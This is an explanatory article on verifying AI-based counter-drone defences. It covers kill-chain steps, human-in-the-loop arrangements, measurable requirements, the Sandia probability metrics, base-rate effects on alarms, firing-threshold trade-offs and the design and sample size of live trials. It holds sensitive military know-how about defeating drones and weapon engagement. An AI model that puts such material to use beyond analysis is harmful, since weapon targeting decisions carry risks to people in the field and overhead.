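# Verifying AI-Based Defences Against Autonomous Weapons, and How They Fail in Conflict

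## What these defences do and what a test must establish

A counter-drone defence is the system of sensors, software, crew and weapons with which an armed force detects, identifies and stops hostile drones. Many of the newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning, in which software learns from examples (thousands of labelled pictures of drones and birds, say) instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most of the interest in AI comes from the speed and number of attacking drones. According to the Ukrainian prime minister, Russia launched 2,100 jet-propelled attack drones and 136 missiles at Ukraine in the first three weeks of September 2026 (Military Times, *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield*, 2026). A commander facing one of those drones may have only a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

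Armed forces are buying accordingly. The Dutch navy plans to put interceptor drones with AI-based homing on its warships, as C4ISRNET's *Dutch Navy to equip fleet with Destinus C-UAS interceptor drones* (2026) reported. The Pentagon is testing an AI-driven gun turret whose suppliers claim a cost starting at seven dollars per target, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*. A buyer can't learn from the price of a shot how often it hits, or what it hits. That takes testing, which has to start from a clear account of what the defence does and what it faces. Most public evidence concerns small aerial drones, many still flown by remote pilots, and good results against those may not carry over to weapons that pick their own targets.

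### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes. A much-quoted one comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's policy directive on the subject. An autonomous weapon, on this definition, is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive; the wording here is that of January 2023.)

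The definition depends on the operator's role in choosing the target, and the Congressional Research Service points out that technical sophistication has little to do with it. The Israeli Harpy could detect and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous for that reason. A new drone with image recognition falls outside the definition if a person picks each target.

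Most attack drones in Ukraine are much less autonomous than the Harpy. An operator watches the drone's video and steers it into the target over a radio or cable link. Drones with terminal guidance fall between these and the Harpy. The operator picks the target, and software guides the drone to it in the last seconds, even if the link fails. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, for example, the operator flew the weapon and gave up control only for the final dive. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator chooses the target. Russia's V2U attack drone may be autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence describes it that way, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but this account comes from one side in the war.

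The same machine may also count as autonomous or not, depending on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to carry out an entire mission under an operator's supervision, yet Just Security cites the company's chief executive as saying that a person must still approve each attack. A defender watching an Altius approach could not tell whether a person had to approve its attack. For testing, whether a weapon is called autonomous matters less than properties that an instrument can measure, such as its size and speed, how it navigates, and whether it transmits anything.

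### Why a silent drone is harder to stop

Radio is still the most common way to control a small drone, and two of the standard defences depend on it. Radio detection uses receivers to pick up the signals between drone and pilot, while jamming overwhelms those signals with noise. Jamming disrupts the control link but does not damage the aircraft, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, which describes a July 2026 handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. A drone can sometimes overcome jamming by changing frequency or relying on its own software.

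Both defences fail against a drone that has no radio link. An autonomous weapon can operate without one because nobody needs to steer it. A fibre-optic drone has a pilot, who controls it through a thin cable that it trails behind it. Such drones are hard to detect in the electromagnetic spectrum, and disruption of the control link is negligible, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*. A drone that emits no radio signal is therefore not necessarily autonomous. Defeating fibre-optic drones shows that a defence can work without a radio link to exploit, but it doesn't test the defence against a weapon that chooses its own target.

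Other electronic methods are still partly effective. Jamming or faking satellite navigation signals works on a drone that relies on them, but not on one that steers by camera. Hacking the operator's devices or data links is of little use when no operator is in contact with the drone. Against drones these methods can't stop, the defender must find the drone by radar, camera or microphone and then physically hit it.

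That shift makes recognition harder. A radio receiver that picks up a known control signal has detected a drone and largely identified its model. A radar echo carries much less information, and a small drone can look like a large bird. AI now does much of the work of telling them apart and of sorting friend from foe, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *C-UAS* describes. Physical interception also requires a far more exact position than jamming does. The task force's handbook draws on a joint exercise in October 2025 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where defenders faced drones under radio, cellular and fibre-optic control and others flying pre-set routes. The jammers lacked range, and defenders had trouble catching drones with nets and hitting them with rifles at night. The handbook recommends layering several methods, so testing any one of them does not prove that the whole defence works.

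### One engagement, step by step

Military writers call the steps that lead to an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes how software can take over many of these steps. A test that the Amsterdam software company Intelic ran in late September 2026 shows them in order. It took place at a disused Dutch airbase by the North Sea, with a mock enemy drone as the attacker. Intelic supplied Nexus, a program that connects other companies' radars, cameras and interceptors to one control panel.

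Sensing comes first. Several radars, sensors and cameras scanned the sky, and radar detected the target. Most radars detect targets with conventional signal processing, in which software compares each echo with the background and reports those that stand out. Some defences switch sensors on in turn, using microphones, which emit no signal, to trigger a radar for just long enough to collect the necessary data.

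Tracking turns detections into a track, the running record of one object's position and motion. This too is mainly conventional mathematics. A filter predicts where the object should be at the next reading, compares the prediction with what the sensor returns, and corrects the estimate. When several sensors detect the same drone, the software must also recognise that their reports describe one object. The sensors need a common message format for this. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) developed one called SAPIENT. Dstl's *Security breach averted* credits the format with helping Dutch forces to intercept numerous drones at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. Dstl is praising its own product, and it gives no count of drones that got through.

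The next step is classification, which means deciding what kind of object is being tracked. These defences use machine learning mostly for this step. In the Intelic test, a reconnaissance drone flew out and examined the target with image recognition. An image recognition model gives each possible label a score and outputs the highest-scoring label if its score passes a threshold the engineers have set.

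Identification is the separate task of deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Military Times reported that Nexus identified the object as an enemy attack and that the reconnaissance drone then verified an enemy drone. But a picture shows only the type of aircraft, and both armies may fly the same type. To establish whose drone it is, a defence needs other evidence: the direction it came from, a list of friendly flights, or a valid coded reply to a query from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Conventional software and people handle most of this. In a test with a single mock enemy, the engineers knew beforehand whose drone it was.

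Then someone must decide whether to fire. At the Dutch airbase, a person made the final decision to launch, but software shaped it because the person acted on what Nexus and the image check displayed. Intelic engineer Anika Kempter told Military Times that automation can cut minutes from the time between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. That is plausible for Ukraine, where units sometimes still pass operational decisions by chat message or phone call.

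The effector is the part that stops the target. Intelic's was an interceptor drone with onboard AI to steer it at high speed. The Dutch navy's future interceptor, the Hornet B2 from the defence firm Destinus, also uses AI, but only to process camera and infrared images for the final approach. Before that, a rocket booster launches it from a canister and it cruises on electric power. Machine learning is optional for effectors too. The Nexis, an interceptor from the Ukrainian company WinFly, has shot down a Shahed attack drone, but a pilot still flies it by hand, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s New Nexis Interceptor Downs Its First Shahed* reported. WinFly wants it to be fully autonomous within the coming year.

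The last step is to check that the target is down, usually by seeing that its track has ended, finding wreckage on camera, or having a person look. The published account of the Intelic test ends at the interception, before this step. The check deserves more attention than it gets, because a crew that wrongly believes it has shot down a drone will turn to the next target while the first flies on. Even a successful interception can come too late, since a reconnaissance drone may have done its job after a few minutes of filming, according to the task force's handbook.

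### Who decides to fire

In the Intelic test, a person approved the shot, and nothing would have launched without that approval. This arrangement is known as a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the defence fires unless a person vetoes it; the Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A third kind of defence leaves people out of the decision. The American company Fortem claims to have demonstrated this with five interceptions that its SkyDome software planned and coordinated with "no human involvement", as Unmanned Airspace reported. Under the Pentagon's definition, both the second and third kinds of defence are autonomous weapons.

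Each arrangement calls for a different test. Where a person approves every shot, that person's judgement is part of the system, so a trial that leaves out the crew, or replaces them with the company's own engineers, does not test the system that will be used. Where a person can veto a shot, they need enough time to do so. If the operator has two seconds and needs four to understand the screen, the defence has no human check in practice, even if its manual describes one. Where nobody is involved in the decision, each wrong identification can lead directly to a shot.

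Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process in the test could be fully autonomous, and technically it may well be. But a person at the airbase approved the launch against one particular object, so the test gives no evidence of how the system would behave without a person making that decision. Human approval also did not cover everything that followed, because the interceptor's own guidance then had to stay with that object.

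### What kinds of test there are

The Pentagon's directive requires "verification and validation" of such weapons, as well as developmental and operational testing, but defines none of these terms. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking whether it is fit for its purpose. If a specification calls for recognising a quadcopter at one kilometre against a clear sky, a defence can do so every time, and so pass verification, but still be useless to a unit whose attackers come in low in front of trees. Verification cannot reveal this fault because the fault is in the specification itself.

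Engineers run developmental tests while the design can still change. They control the conditions, often varying one thing at a time, so that they can find out why something failed. In operational tests, ordinary service members use the equipment as they would in war, in realistic weather and terrain, against people playing an enemy who reacts. The Pentagon requires weapons to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

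By that measure, the Intelic event was a demonstration at the developmental end of testing. Engineers watched the screens, the target was a stand-in, and the published account describes one interception without giving the number of attempts. The event shows that radar detection, image checking and an interceptor can work together from a single panel, which Military Times describes as a first for this interface. It does not show how reliably they do so, which is a pressing question because Ukrainian forces are already receiving the command software. The makers of the Pentagon's seven-dollar turret have disclosed even less. Their chief executive told Shephard that it had completed "a large number" of tests but could give no details.

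### The two errors

A defence can go wrong in two ways that matter to the people beneath it. It can let an attacker through (testers call this attacker a leaker), or it can engage the wrong object, such as a friendly drone, an airliner or a bird. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers force against any person or object that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

A failure at any step can let an attacker through. The radar may miss the drone, the filter may lose the track, the model may label it a bird, the commander may hesitate, or the interceptor may fly past. If each of the six steps from sensing to defeat succeeded 95 times in 100, given success at the steps before it, the defence would stop only about 74 attackers in 100 (0.95⁶). A high score for the recognition software is therefore, by itself, little evidence of how well the whole defence works.

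Most wrong engagements come from classification and identification, the middle steps of the chain. At these steps, reducing the number of missed attackers increases the number of mistaken shots, and vice versa. If engineers lower the score at which the software classifies an object as hostile, the defence mistakes fewer attackers for birds but fires at more birds. The Pentagon's directive defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a defence cannot meet it by never firing. The acceptable level depends on where the defence is used, and is higher in a trench under attack than at an airport.

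A tester therefore has to measure both errors in the same trial and at the same setting, with objects in the sky that the defence should leave alone. The account of the Intelic test mentions only one target, which was hostile. Engineers could repeat that test to learn how often hostile targets get through, but they would still not know how often the defence would fire on a friendly aircraft.

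## Setting requirements that a test can check

Testers can count leakers and wrong engagements in a trial, but the counts mean little until someone has decided how many of each are too many. An order to "protect this site" does not set those limits or specify which part of the site matters, what might attack it, or in what weather. A supplier could therefore claim to have met it by shooting down one slow quadcopter on a clear afternoon.

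### What goes wrong when requirements are vague

A good set of requirements should let one company design an acceptable system and a separate team work out how to test it. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers military autonomous systems in general, this works for hardware, power and communications but often fails for behaviour. Nobody can list every situation an autonomous system will meet, and an action that is right in one may be wrong in another.

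The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool while avoiding other objects. Engineers without expertise in autonomy may write detailed rules, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". These contradict each other, because the tool is an object. If the engineers replace the first rule with a list of forbidden objects, the rules allow the arm to hit anything not on the list. They may instead delete every rule that looks untestable, leaving only the general goal, so the designer has to guess the rest.

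Requirements for a counter-drone defence can fail in the same ways. A requirement to engage every hostile drone and never engage a friendly one cannot be met, because the defence will sometimes have poor evidence of whose drone it is tracking. A requirement that lists enemy models will omit any that enter service later. A requirement stripped of all its specifics, such as "protect this site", is too vague to test.

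Vague requirements also hide assumptions. A sentry at a depot doesn't need a written rule against shooting at an ambulance helicopter, but software does. The Department of Defense points out that plans for using a system traditionally leave out whatever people can infer for themselves, and the designers and testers of an autonomous system need those things in writing. The opposite mistake is to narrow the operating conditions until the requirement is easy to state. Engineers can easily test a defence that only has to work in clear daylight, but an enemy can choose to attack at night.

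The guidebook recommends stating what the system must do, and prescribing how only where the method itself matters. Requirements should set the minimum acceptable performance, use measurable goals where possible, and record the assumed operating conditions and the decisions left to the machine. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system must detect cooperating aircraft at 20 nautical miles or more, a measurable goal that a test flight can show it has missed. It must also "minimize false alarms", but no test could show that it had failed to, because its maker can always say that the remaining alarms were unavoidable.

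### Turning the order into measurable claims

Sandia National Laboratories, an American laboratory that designs security for nuclear weapons and materials, has adapted its methods for stopping intruders on the ground to drones. Its engineer Brooks (2020), in *Development of Metrics and Requirements to Enable Downselection and Evaluation*, lists questions that a site's owners should settle before they look at any product. They include which drones the owners fear, which boundaries matter, how far away the defence must sense and stop a drone, and with what confidence. For a fuel depot, the answers might look like this (the figures are invented, apart from the distance and speed, which come from a Sandia example):

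| | Vague wording | Wording that a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The site | Six fuel tanks and the crew's quarters; attackers must stop at least 564 m away |
| Targets | Hostile drones | Single fixed-wing drones of up to 25 kg and 130 m/s, with or without a radio link |
| Operating conditions | All weather | Day and night, visibility above 3 km, wind below 12 m/s, birds at normal autumn numbers |
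| Leakers | Very few | At most 10 in 100 attackers |
| Wrong engagements | None | At most 1 in 1,000 friendly drone flights within range |

Naming the asset to be defended means choosing among assets, because few units can defend everything equally well. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, makes a prioritized protection list part of planning.

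A military size class is too broad to define the targets in a requirement. The manual's Group 2 covers drones of 21 to 55 pounds that fly at 101 to 250 knots, so the fastest gives a defender only about 40% of the time that the slowest does. Drones also differ in how well they withstand the defender's weapon. *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) modelled a weapon that disables electronics with microwave pulses. Its predicted chance of success was close to 100% within milliseconds against vulnerable drones, but could stay below 50% against hardened ones even after long exposure. These results are calculated, not measured in trials, but they show why a required success rate should specify which drone it applies to.

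The limit on leakers should depend on how much damage the asset can bear and how many attacks its owners expect. Suppose two drones attack the depot each day, or 730 a year. A defence that stops 90% of them lets 73 through. If the depot could survive only one leaker a year, the defence would have to stop 99.86%, which is probably beyond any single layer. The owners would then need several layers, or thicker walls around the tanks.

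No finite number of test flights can prove that a defence meets a limit of zero wrong engagements. Testers can show only that the rate of wrong engagements is probably below some figure, and the lower the figure, the more flights they need. The owners may also want separate limits for friendly drones and for aircraft with people aboard.

### The Sandia metrics

*Development Of Metrics And Requirements To Enable Down-selection And Evaluation* (Russell, Kouhestani and colleagues, 2020) reduces an engagement to three probabilities. The probability of sensing is the chance that a sensor raises an alarm when a drone is present. The probability of assessment is the chance that the defence, or an operator looking at a camera image, correctly determines whether a drone or something else caused the alarm. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that the defence turns the drone away from the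 asset or stops its advance. Testers also record where each event happens, and how long assessment and neutralisation take.

Testers measure tracking by track drops and track accuracy. A track drop is a failure to maintain continuous position readings on the drone. Testers count drops separately before assessment, between assessment and neutralisation, and after neutralisation has begun, because a drop that hardly matters at long range can make an interceptor miss in its final approach. Track accuracy is the distance between the drone's position as reported by the defence and as recorded by a satellite-navigation logger on the drone.

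The last items on the list are alarm rates. The nuisance alarm rate is the number of alarms per day that the crew traces to a harmless cause, such as a bird or bad weather, and the false alarm rate is the number per day for which nobody can find a cause. Birds and weather change with the seasons, so the rates from a short trial can be misleading. *A Graded Approach to the Testing and Evaluation of Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Kouhestani, Birch and colleagues, 2017) allots less than two months of alarm recording to a limited evaluation and six months to a full one, in surroundings like those where the defence will operate.

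Buyers should check that suppliers use these words in the same sense. *Integrated Sensing, Communication and Control enabled Agile UAV Swarm* (2026) follows the usual practice of sensor engineers and uses "detection" to mean correctly confirming that a target is there, with no separate step to establish what caused the alarm. It expresses false alarms as a probability rather than a daily count. A radar maker's "95% detection" may therefore be closer to Sandia's probability of sensing. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force issued common criteria for trials in March 2026 but published only a summary, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026).

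Sandia developed its metrics for guarded sites, and they leave two gaps for an army facing autonomous weapons. The first is that assessment stops at classification. That may be enough at a nuclear plant where nobody has permission to fly a drone, but an army with its own drones overhead also needs to measure identification. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026) proposes suitable measures for a civilian scheme in which aircraft transmit an identity code. They include the chance of reaching no valid identity decision, the chance of reporting the wrong identity, and the time taken to decide.

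The other gap is in the definition of neutralisation. Russell and colleagues count a drone as neutralised once it is "no longer under the control of the original pilot". That definition does not fit a weapon that flies without a pilot, so a requirement for such targets should count a success only if the weapon physically stops or turns away before the boundary.

### Multiplying the steps

In Sandia's terms, a defence has detected a drone only when it has both sensed it and assessed it correctly. The probability of detection is therefore the product of the two:

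detection = sensing × assessment = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

If the defence neutralises 80% of the drones it detects, its overall effectiveness is:

0.855 × 0.80 = 0.684

The defence stops about 68 of every 100 attackers and lets 32 through, about three times the depot's limit of 10. A better interceptor alone would not be enough, because the defence detects only 85.5% of attackers, and even a perfect interceptor would let more than 10 through. The depot needs better sensing or assessment first.

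Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if testers measure each one among drones that passed the previous step. For example, an interceptor may hit 80% of its targets when engineers supply the targets' exact positions but far fewer when it relies on the defence's own tracks, so testers should use the second figure in the calculation.

Each probability also applies only to the conditions in which testers measured it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (CUAS) Security Performance Metrics and Requirements* (2020) gives a hypothetical example with probabilities of 0.9 for sensing at 1,000 metres, 0.8 for assessment at 500 metres and 0.9 for neutralisation at 300 metres, all for a specified threat in daylight and good weather. The presentation multiplies these, rounding down at each step, to get 60%, and follows that figure with the question "Is this good enough?"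 Without the rounding at each step, the result is about 65%.

The defence in this example would be too slow for most drones, because neutralisation takes 60 seconds. If it starts when assessment is complete at 500 metres and has to finish by 300, the drone can cover only 200 metres in that minute, which is 3.3 metres per second, or about the speed of a jogger. The calculated 60% would not hold against a faster drone, however carefully the testers had measured each probability.

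### Working backwards from the asset

To avoid this problem, Russell and colleagues start at the place where the defence must have stopped the drone and work outwards. In their example the drone flies at 290 miles per hour, about 130 metres per second, carries explosives, and must get no closer to people than 1,850 feet, or 564 metres. They leave the defence's reaction time open. With an assumed 15 seconds from first sensing to neutralisation, the sum is:

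130 m/s × 15 s = 1,950 m

1,950 m + 564 m = 2,514 m

The defence must sense the drone about 2.5 kilometres from the people it protects. Every extra second of reaction time adds 130 metres.

The same method sets a deadline for each step. Suppose that assessment takes 4 of the 15 seconds, the decision to fire 3, and the interceptor's flight 8. Assessment must then be complete by the time the drone is 2.0 kilometres away, and the decision by the time it is 1.6 kilometres away. A camera that can't tell a drone from a bird beyond 1 kilometre fails the requirement, whatever the radar's range.

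A longer sensing distance can also allow time for a second shot. Adding 8 seconds for a second interceptor would increase the required distance to about 3.6 kilometres. If each interceptor had an 80% chance of stopping a drone, independently of the other, the two together would stop 96% of detected drones and raise overall effectiveness from 68% to 82%. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss for the same reason, such as a target too fast for them to catch.

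The sensing distance is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. The 1,850 feet matches a figure on the *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Card* (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where it is the preferred evacuation distance for a suitcase bomb with 50 pounds of explosive. The mandatory evacuation distance for the same bomb is only 150 feet, and using that would cut the sensing distance to 2.0 kilometres. Russell and colleagues also assume a payload of 55 pounds, but in the U.S. Army manual 55 pounds is the upper weight limit for the class, so an aircraft carrying that payload would exceed it. Both choices err on the side of safety, but an overcautious distance could rule out a defence that would have worked.

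The range a sensor needs also depends on its position, because the 2.5 kilometres is measured from the depot. A radar 1 kilometre in front of the depot needs a range of only 1.5 kilometres against a drone that comes straight over it, but 3.5 kilometres against one from the opposite side. Hills, buildings and trees can block the radar's view at much shorter distances. The requirement should therefore give the sensing distance for each direction and height of approach.

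### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose that 1,000 harmless objects, mostly birds, produce tracks near the depot each day, along with the two hostile drones. The recognition software correctly labels 95% of drones and mislabels 1% of harmless tracks as drones. On an average day it produces:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong alarms

2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct alarms

Only 1.9 of the 11.9 alarms, or 16%, are real. The software mistakes just 1% of harmless tracks for drones, but there are 500 harmless tracks for every drone. Recognising every drone would raise the share of real alarms only to 17%. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the error rate on harmless tracks to about 0.2%.

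The same software at a front line with 200 hostile drones a day, and the same number of birds, would raise 190 correct alarms and 10 wrong ones, so 95% of alarms would be real. A supplier can quote either percentage truthfully, so a requirement should limit the number of wrong alarms per day and state how many harmless tracks the testers should expect.

Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. At the depot, this software labels about 99.0% of all tracks correctly, but a program that called every object a bird would score 99.8% and never detect a drone. The wrong alarms also do harm. Russell and colleagues warn that crews who deal with many nuisance alarms soon start to assume that every alarm is one.

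### Choosing the firing threshold

The table shows the trade-off between missed drones and false alarms for three possible settings at the depot. With a high threshold, a track needs a high score before the software labels it a drone. The middle row uses the assumed figures above, and the figures in the other two rows are also assumed.

| Threshold | Drones recognised | Harmless tracks mislabelled | Drones missed in 100 days | Wrong alarms in 100 days | Alarms that are real |
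|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 | 62% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 16% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 2 | 5,000 | 4% |

Moving from the high to the middle setting catches 30 more drones and adds 900 wrong alarms, or 30 for each extra drone. Moving from the middle to the low setting catches only 8 more drones and adds 500 wrong alarms for each. Anyone who picks the middle setting has in effect decided that catching one more drone is worth 30 wrong alarms but not 500.

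A wrong alarm leads to a wrong shot only if the later checks by the camera and crew fail to stop it. If they stop 99 in every 100 wrong alarms, the middle setting leads to 10 wrong shots in 100 days and the low setting to 50.

Decision theory gives a simple rule for the shot itself. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *L* the harm from letting a hostile drone through, and *W* the harm from shooting at the wrong object. Leaving aside the chance that the shot misses, firing causes less expected harm than waiting when:

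*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If a wrong shot would be nine times as bad as a leaker, the defence should fire only when *p* is above 90%. In the example, an alarm at the front line has a 95% chance of being real and would meet this requirement, but an alarm from the same software at the depot has only a 16% chance, so the crew would need further evidence before firing. An alarm threshold that suits one place can therefore be wrong for another, even when the software and the judgement of how bad each error is are the same.

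The formula cannot supply *L* and *W*, which depend on how much the owners value the fuel, the lives of the crew and the lives of people in aircraft overhead. An engineer has no special authority to settle that. Russell (2019), in *CUAS Security Performance Metrics and Requirements*, describes requirements as a balance between security risks and legal or policy risks, and asks decision-makers what loss of life, mission or materials they would accept. Engineers should show how often each kind of error would occur at each threshold, so that decision-makers can choose one instead of leaving the choice to the supplier's default setting.

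American policy gives commanders of domestic bases wide discretion. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on guidance signed in December 2025, says the department intentionally avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave commanders 60 days to issue procedures for their own installations. This makes sense because a local commander knows the site and its usual air traffic. But the commander is responsible for the base, and a wrong shot may kill people who have nothing to do with it. It would be better for a higher authority, advised by aviation regulators, to cap the rate of wrong engagements, and for the commander to choose a threshold that keeps the rate under that cap.

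Both decisions should come before the trial. *A Certification and Evaluation Approach to Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Kouhestani, Birch and colleagues, 2017) derives the pass or fail criteria from the requirements. A supplier who picks the threshold after seeing the results can choose whichever setting happened to look best on those flights. If commanders can change the threshold in service, testers need results for every setting the commanders may use.

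## Running live trials and judging how much they prove

Once the firing threshold and the limits on both errors are set, testers can plan the flights. Live flying is expensive because every run, meaning one attempt by one target to reach the asset, needs a target drone, a crew, clear airspace and permission to shoot or jam in it. A trial may therefore have only a few dozen runs, and how much it proves depends on how the testers use them and whether they count them all.

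### Choosing scenarios and conditions

Testers begin with scenarios, short descriptions of events the requirement covers. For the fuel depot in the earlier example, one scenario might be a fixed-wing drone with no radio link coming in low over a wood at dusk. Some scenarios should require the defence to do nothing, such as when a friendly drone returns home or a flock of gulls crosses the tanks.

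Next the testers plan which combinations of conditions to fly, so that they can separate the effect of each condition. If they flew whenever the range was free, all the night flights might come in over trees and all the day flights might cross open sky. If the defence then missed more drones at night, nobody could tell whether darkness or trees caused the misses. Testing every combination avoids this problem. Three conditions with two settings each (day or night, sky or trees, radio link or none) make eight combinations, and four runs of each make 32. The testers can compare the 16 day runs with the 16 night runs, then use the same 32 runs to compare trees with sky.

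A cheaper plan uses only four of the eight:

| Combination | Light | Background | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Sky | None |
| 2 | Day | Trees | Present |
| 3 | Night | Sky | Present |
| 4 | Night | Trees | None |

Each setting still appears twice, once with each setting of every other condition. But if the defence fails only in combination 4, the cause could be trees at night, a silent drone at night, or a silent drone in front of trees. The testers would need to run the other four combinations to find out which.

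Averages over the combinations can hide a serious weakness. A defence that always succeeds in seven combinations and always fails in the eighth scores 87.5% overall. An enemy who discovered the eighth would use only that one, and the defence's success rate would fall to zero. Testers should therefore publish the result for each combination, even though four runs of each are too few to prove much.

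The order of flights matters too. Crews improve with practice and equipment heats up during the day, so a team that flies the easy runs first and the hard ones last can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of practice and heat. Randomising the order within each day and each night prevents this.

### Recording and scoring each run

A defence's own display doesn't prove that its tracks were right. Each target should therefore carry a recorder that logs its position by satellite navigation and stores the data on board, because a recorder that transmitted would let the defence detect a target that otherwise emits no radio signals. If the defence jams satellite navigation, the recorder may fail, and the testers need a separate radar or camera to follow the target. All the clocks must also agree, because at 130 metres per second, the top speed in the depot's requirement, a clock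 error of a tenth of a second appears as a position error of 13 metres.

The crew should not know when the test attacks are scheduled. If they expect one at ten past two, they will be watching the sky then, whereas the depot's real crew might see two hostile drones in a day among a thousand birds. Testers can choose the attack times at random and leave long periods without attacks. They should also keep the schedule from the company's engineers, who could otherwise adjust the sensors for each flight.

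The log should record each run's software version, settings, target, weather, time of each step, shots fired and outcome. The testers score the log by rules they wrote before the first flight. Small differences in these rules can change the result a lot. Suppose an interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting on each pass. It scores 50% if a run is a single pass, but 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) if a run allows up to three. Three passes may be realistic against a reconnaissance drone that circles for ten minutes, but an attack drone at full speed will probably leave time for only one.

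The rules must also state when a run does not count. If a target crashes by itself before it comes within range, the run hasn't tested the defence, so the testers can fairly void it. If the defence's radar breaks down, the run counts as a failure, because the radar could break down in war too. Someone independent of the supplier should make these rulings, preferably without knowing whether the run would otherwise have been a success.

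### The European method and its limits

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has published a method for such trials as workshop agreement CWA 18150, *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024). The COURAGEOUS project developed it with money from the European Union's police fund. Interested parties draft and approve a workshop agreement among themselves, and according to its title page, CWA 18150 should not be treated as an official standard.

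The agreement sets out ten standard scenarios: a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a sea border. Its list of test equipment includes satellite-navigation trackers, clock-synchronisation equipment, a weather station and analysers that record radio activity. It also covers test scripts, drone flight paths and a common log format, so that different trials can produce the same kind of data.

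*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) explains why such trials are difficult to design. Developers need repeatable tests under controlled conditions to find a system's limits. Users need to know whether it works at any hour and in any weather, which testers cannot control. A trial that satisfies one group therefore tends to disappoint the other. Police forces and other agencies had already run trials at critical sites, but these were costly and their results did not transfer easily to other places. CWA 18150 is meant to balance the two needs by using fixed scenarios in realistic surroundings. The project tested the method in three large trials, in Greece, Belgium and Spain, using scripts written by future users.

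The method covers detection, tracking and identification, but not the shot itself. In the earlier depot example, it could check whether the defence detects 85.5% of attackers, but not whether it neutralises 80% of those it detects. The researchers use "identification" to mean using a camera to see what a small object is, which is closer to classification than to deciding whose drone it is.

The scenarios come from civilian life. Before writing them, the researchers reviewed more than 200 drone incidents in Europe. They attributed 55% to people who often break the rules without necessarily meaning harm, 25% to criminals and 10% to terrorists. The researchers intended users to add their own scenarios, and an army would need to do so because an enemy in war flies more drones and tries harder to hide them.

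### The American guidelines and Project Flytrap

The March 2026 guidelines from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, require every evaluation of technology against small drones to capture the same core performance data (Smith, 2026, *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*). The aim, according to a summary quoted by DefenseScoop, was to keep data out of "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality". The task force later released the full unclassified text (Department of War, 2026, *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations*).

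Recording the same kinds of data at every exercise could ease the shortage of runs. If five exercises each include six runs against the same type of target, an analyst can combine them into a set of 30, but only if the records cover the same things and the supplier didn't change the software between exercises. Runs from different places and weeks are also stronger evidence than the same number from one afternoon.

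The first exercise to apply the guidelines was Project Flytrap 5.0, which the US Army's V Corps led in Lithuania in May 2026 with British and Australian forces. Soldiers used more than 20 systems, and a team from an Army research command helped to collect and analyse instrument data, which the task force makes available to all the services and its partner agencies. The task force's spokesman reports these details in *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026). He describes the exercise as a success for thorough testing but gives no results for any system, so outsiders can credit Flytrap with better record-keeping but cannot yet tell how well the systems performed.

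### How many runs are enough

The depot's owners accept at most 10 leakers in 100 attackers, so the defence must stop at least 90%. Suppose that its true success rate is exactly 90%. The chance that it succeeds in all of 29 runs is 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times:

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

A defence with a success rate below 90% would have an even smaller chance of succeeding in all 29 runs. If the defence succeeds in all 29, the testers can claim a success rate of at least 90% "with 95% confidence", meaning the procedure would wrongly pass a defence below that limit at most 5 times in 100. With 28 runs, a defence with a 90% success rate has a 5.2% chance of succeeding every time, which is slightly too high. For any other success rate *p*, the testers need the smallest number of runs *n* for which *pⁿ* is no more than 0.05. The table gives the number of runs needed if the plan allows zero, one or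 two failures.

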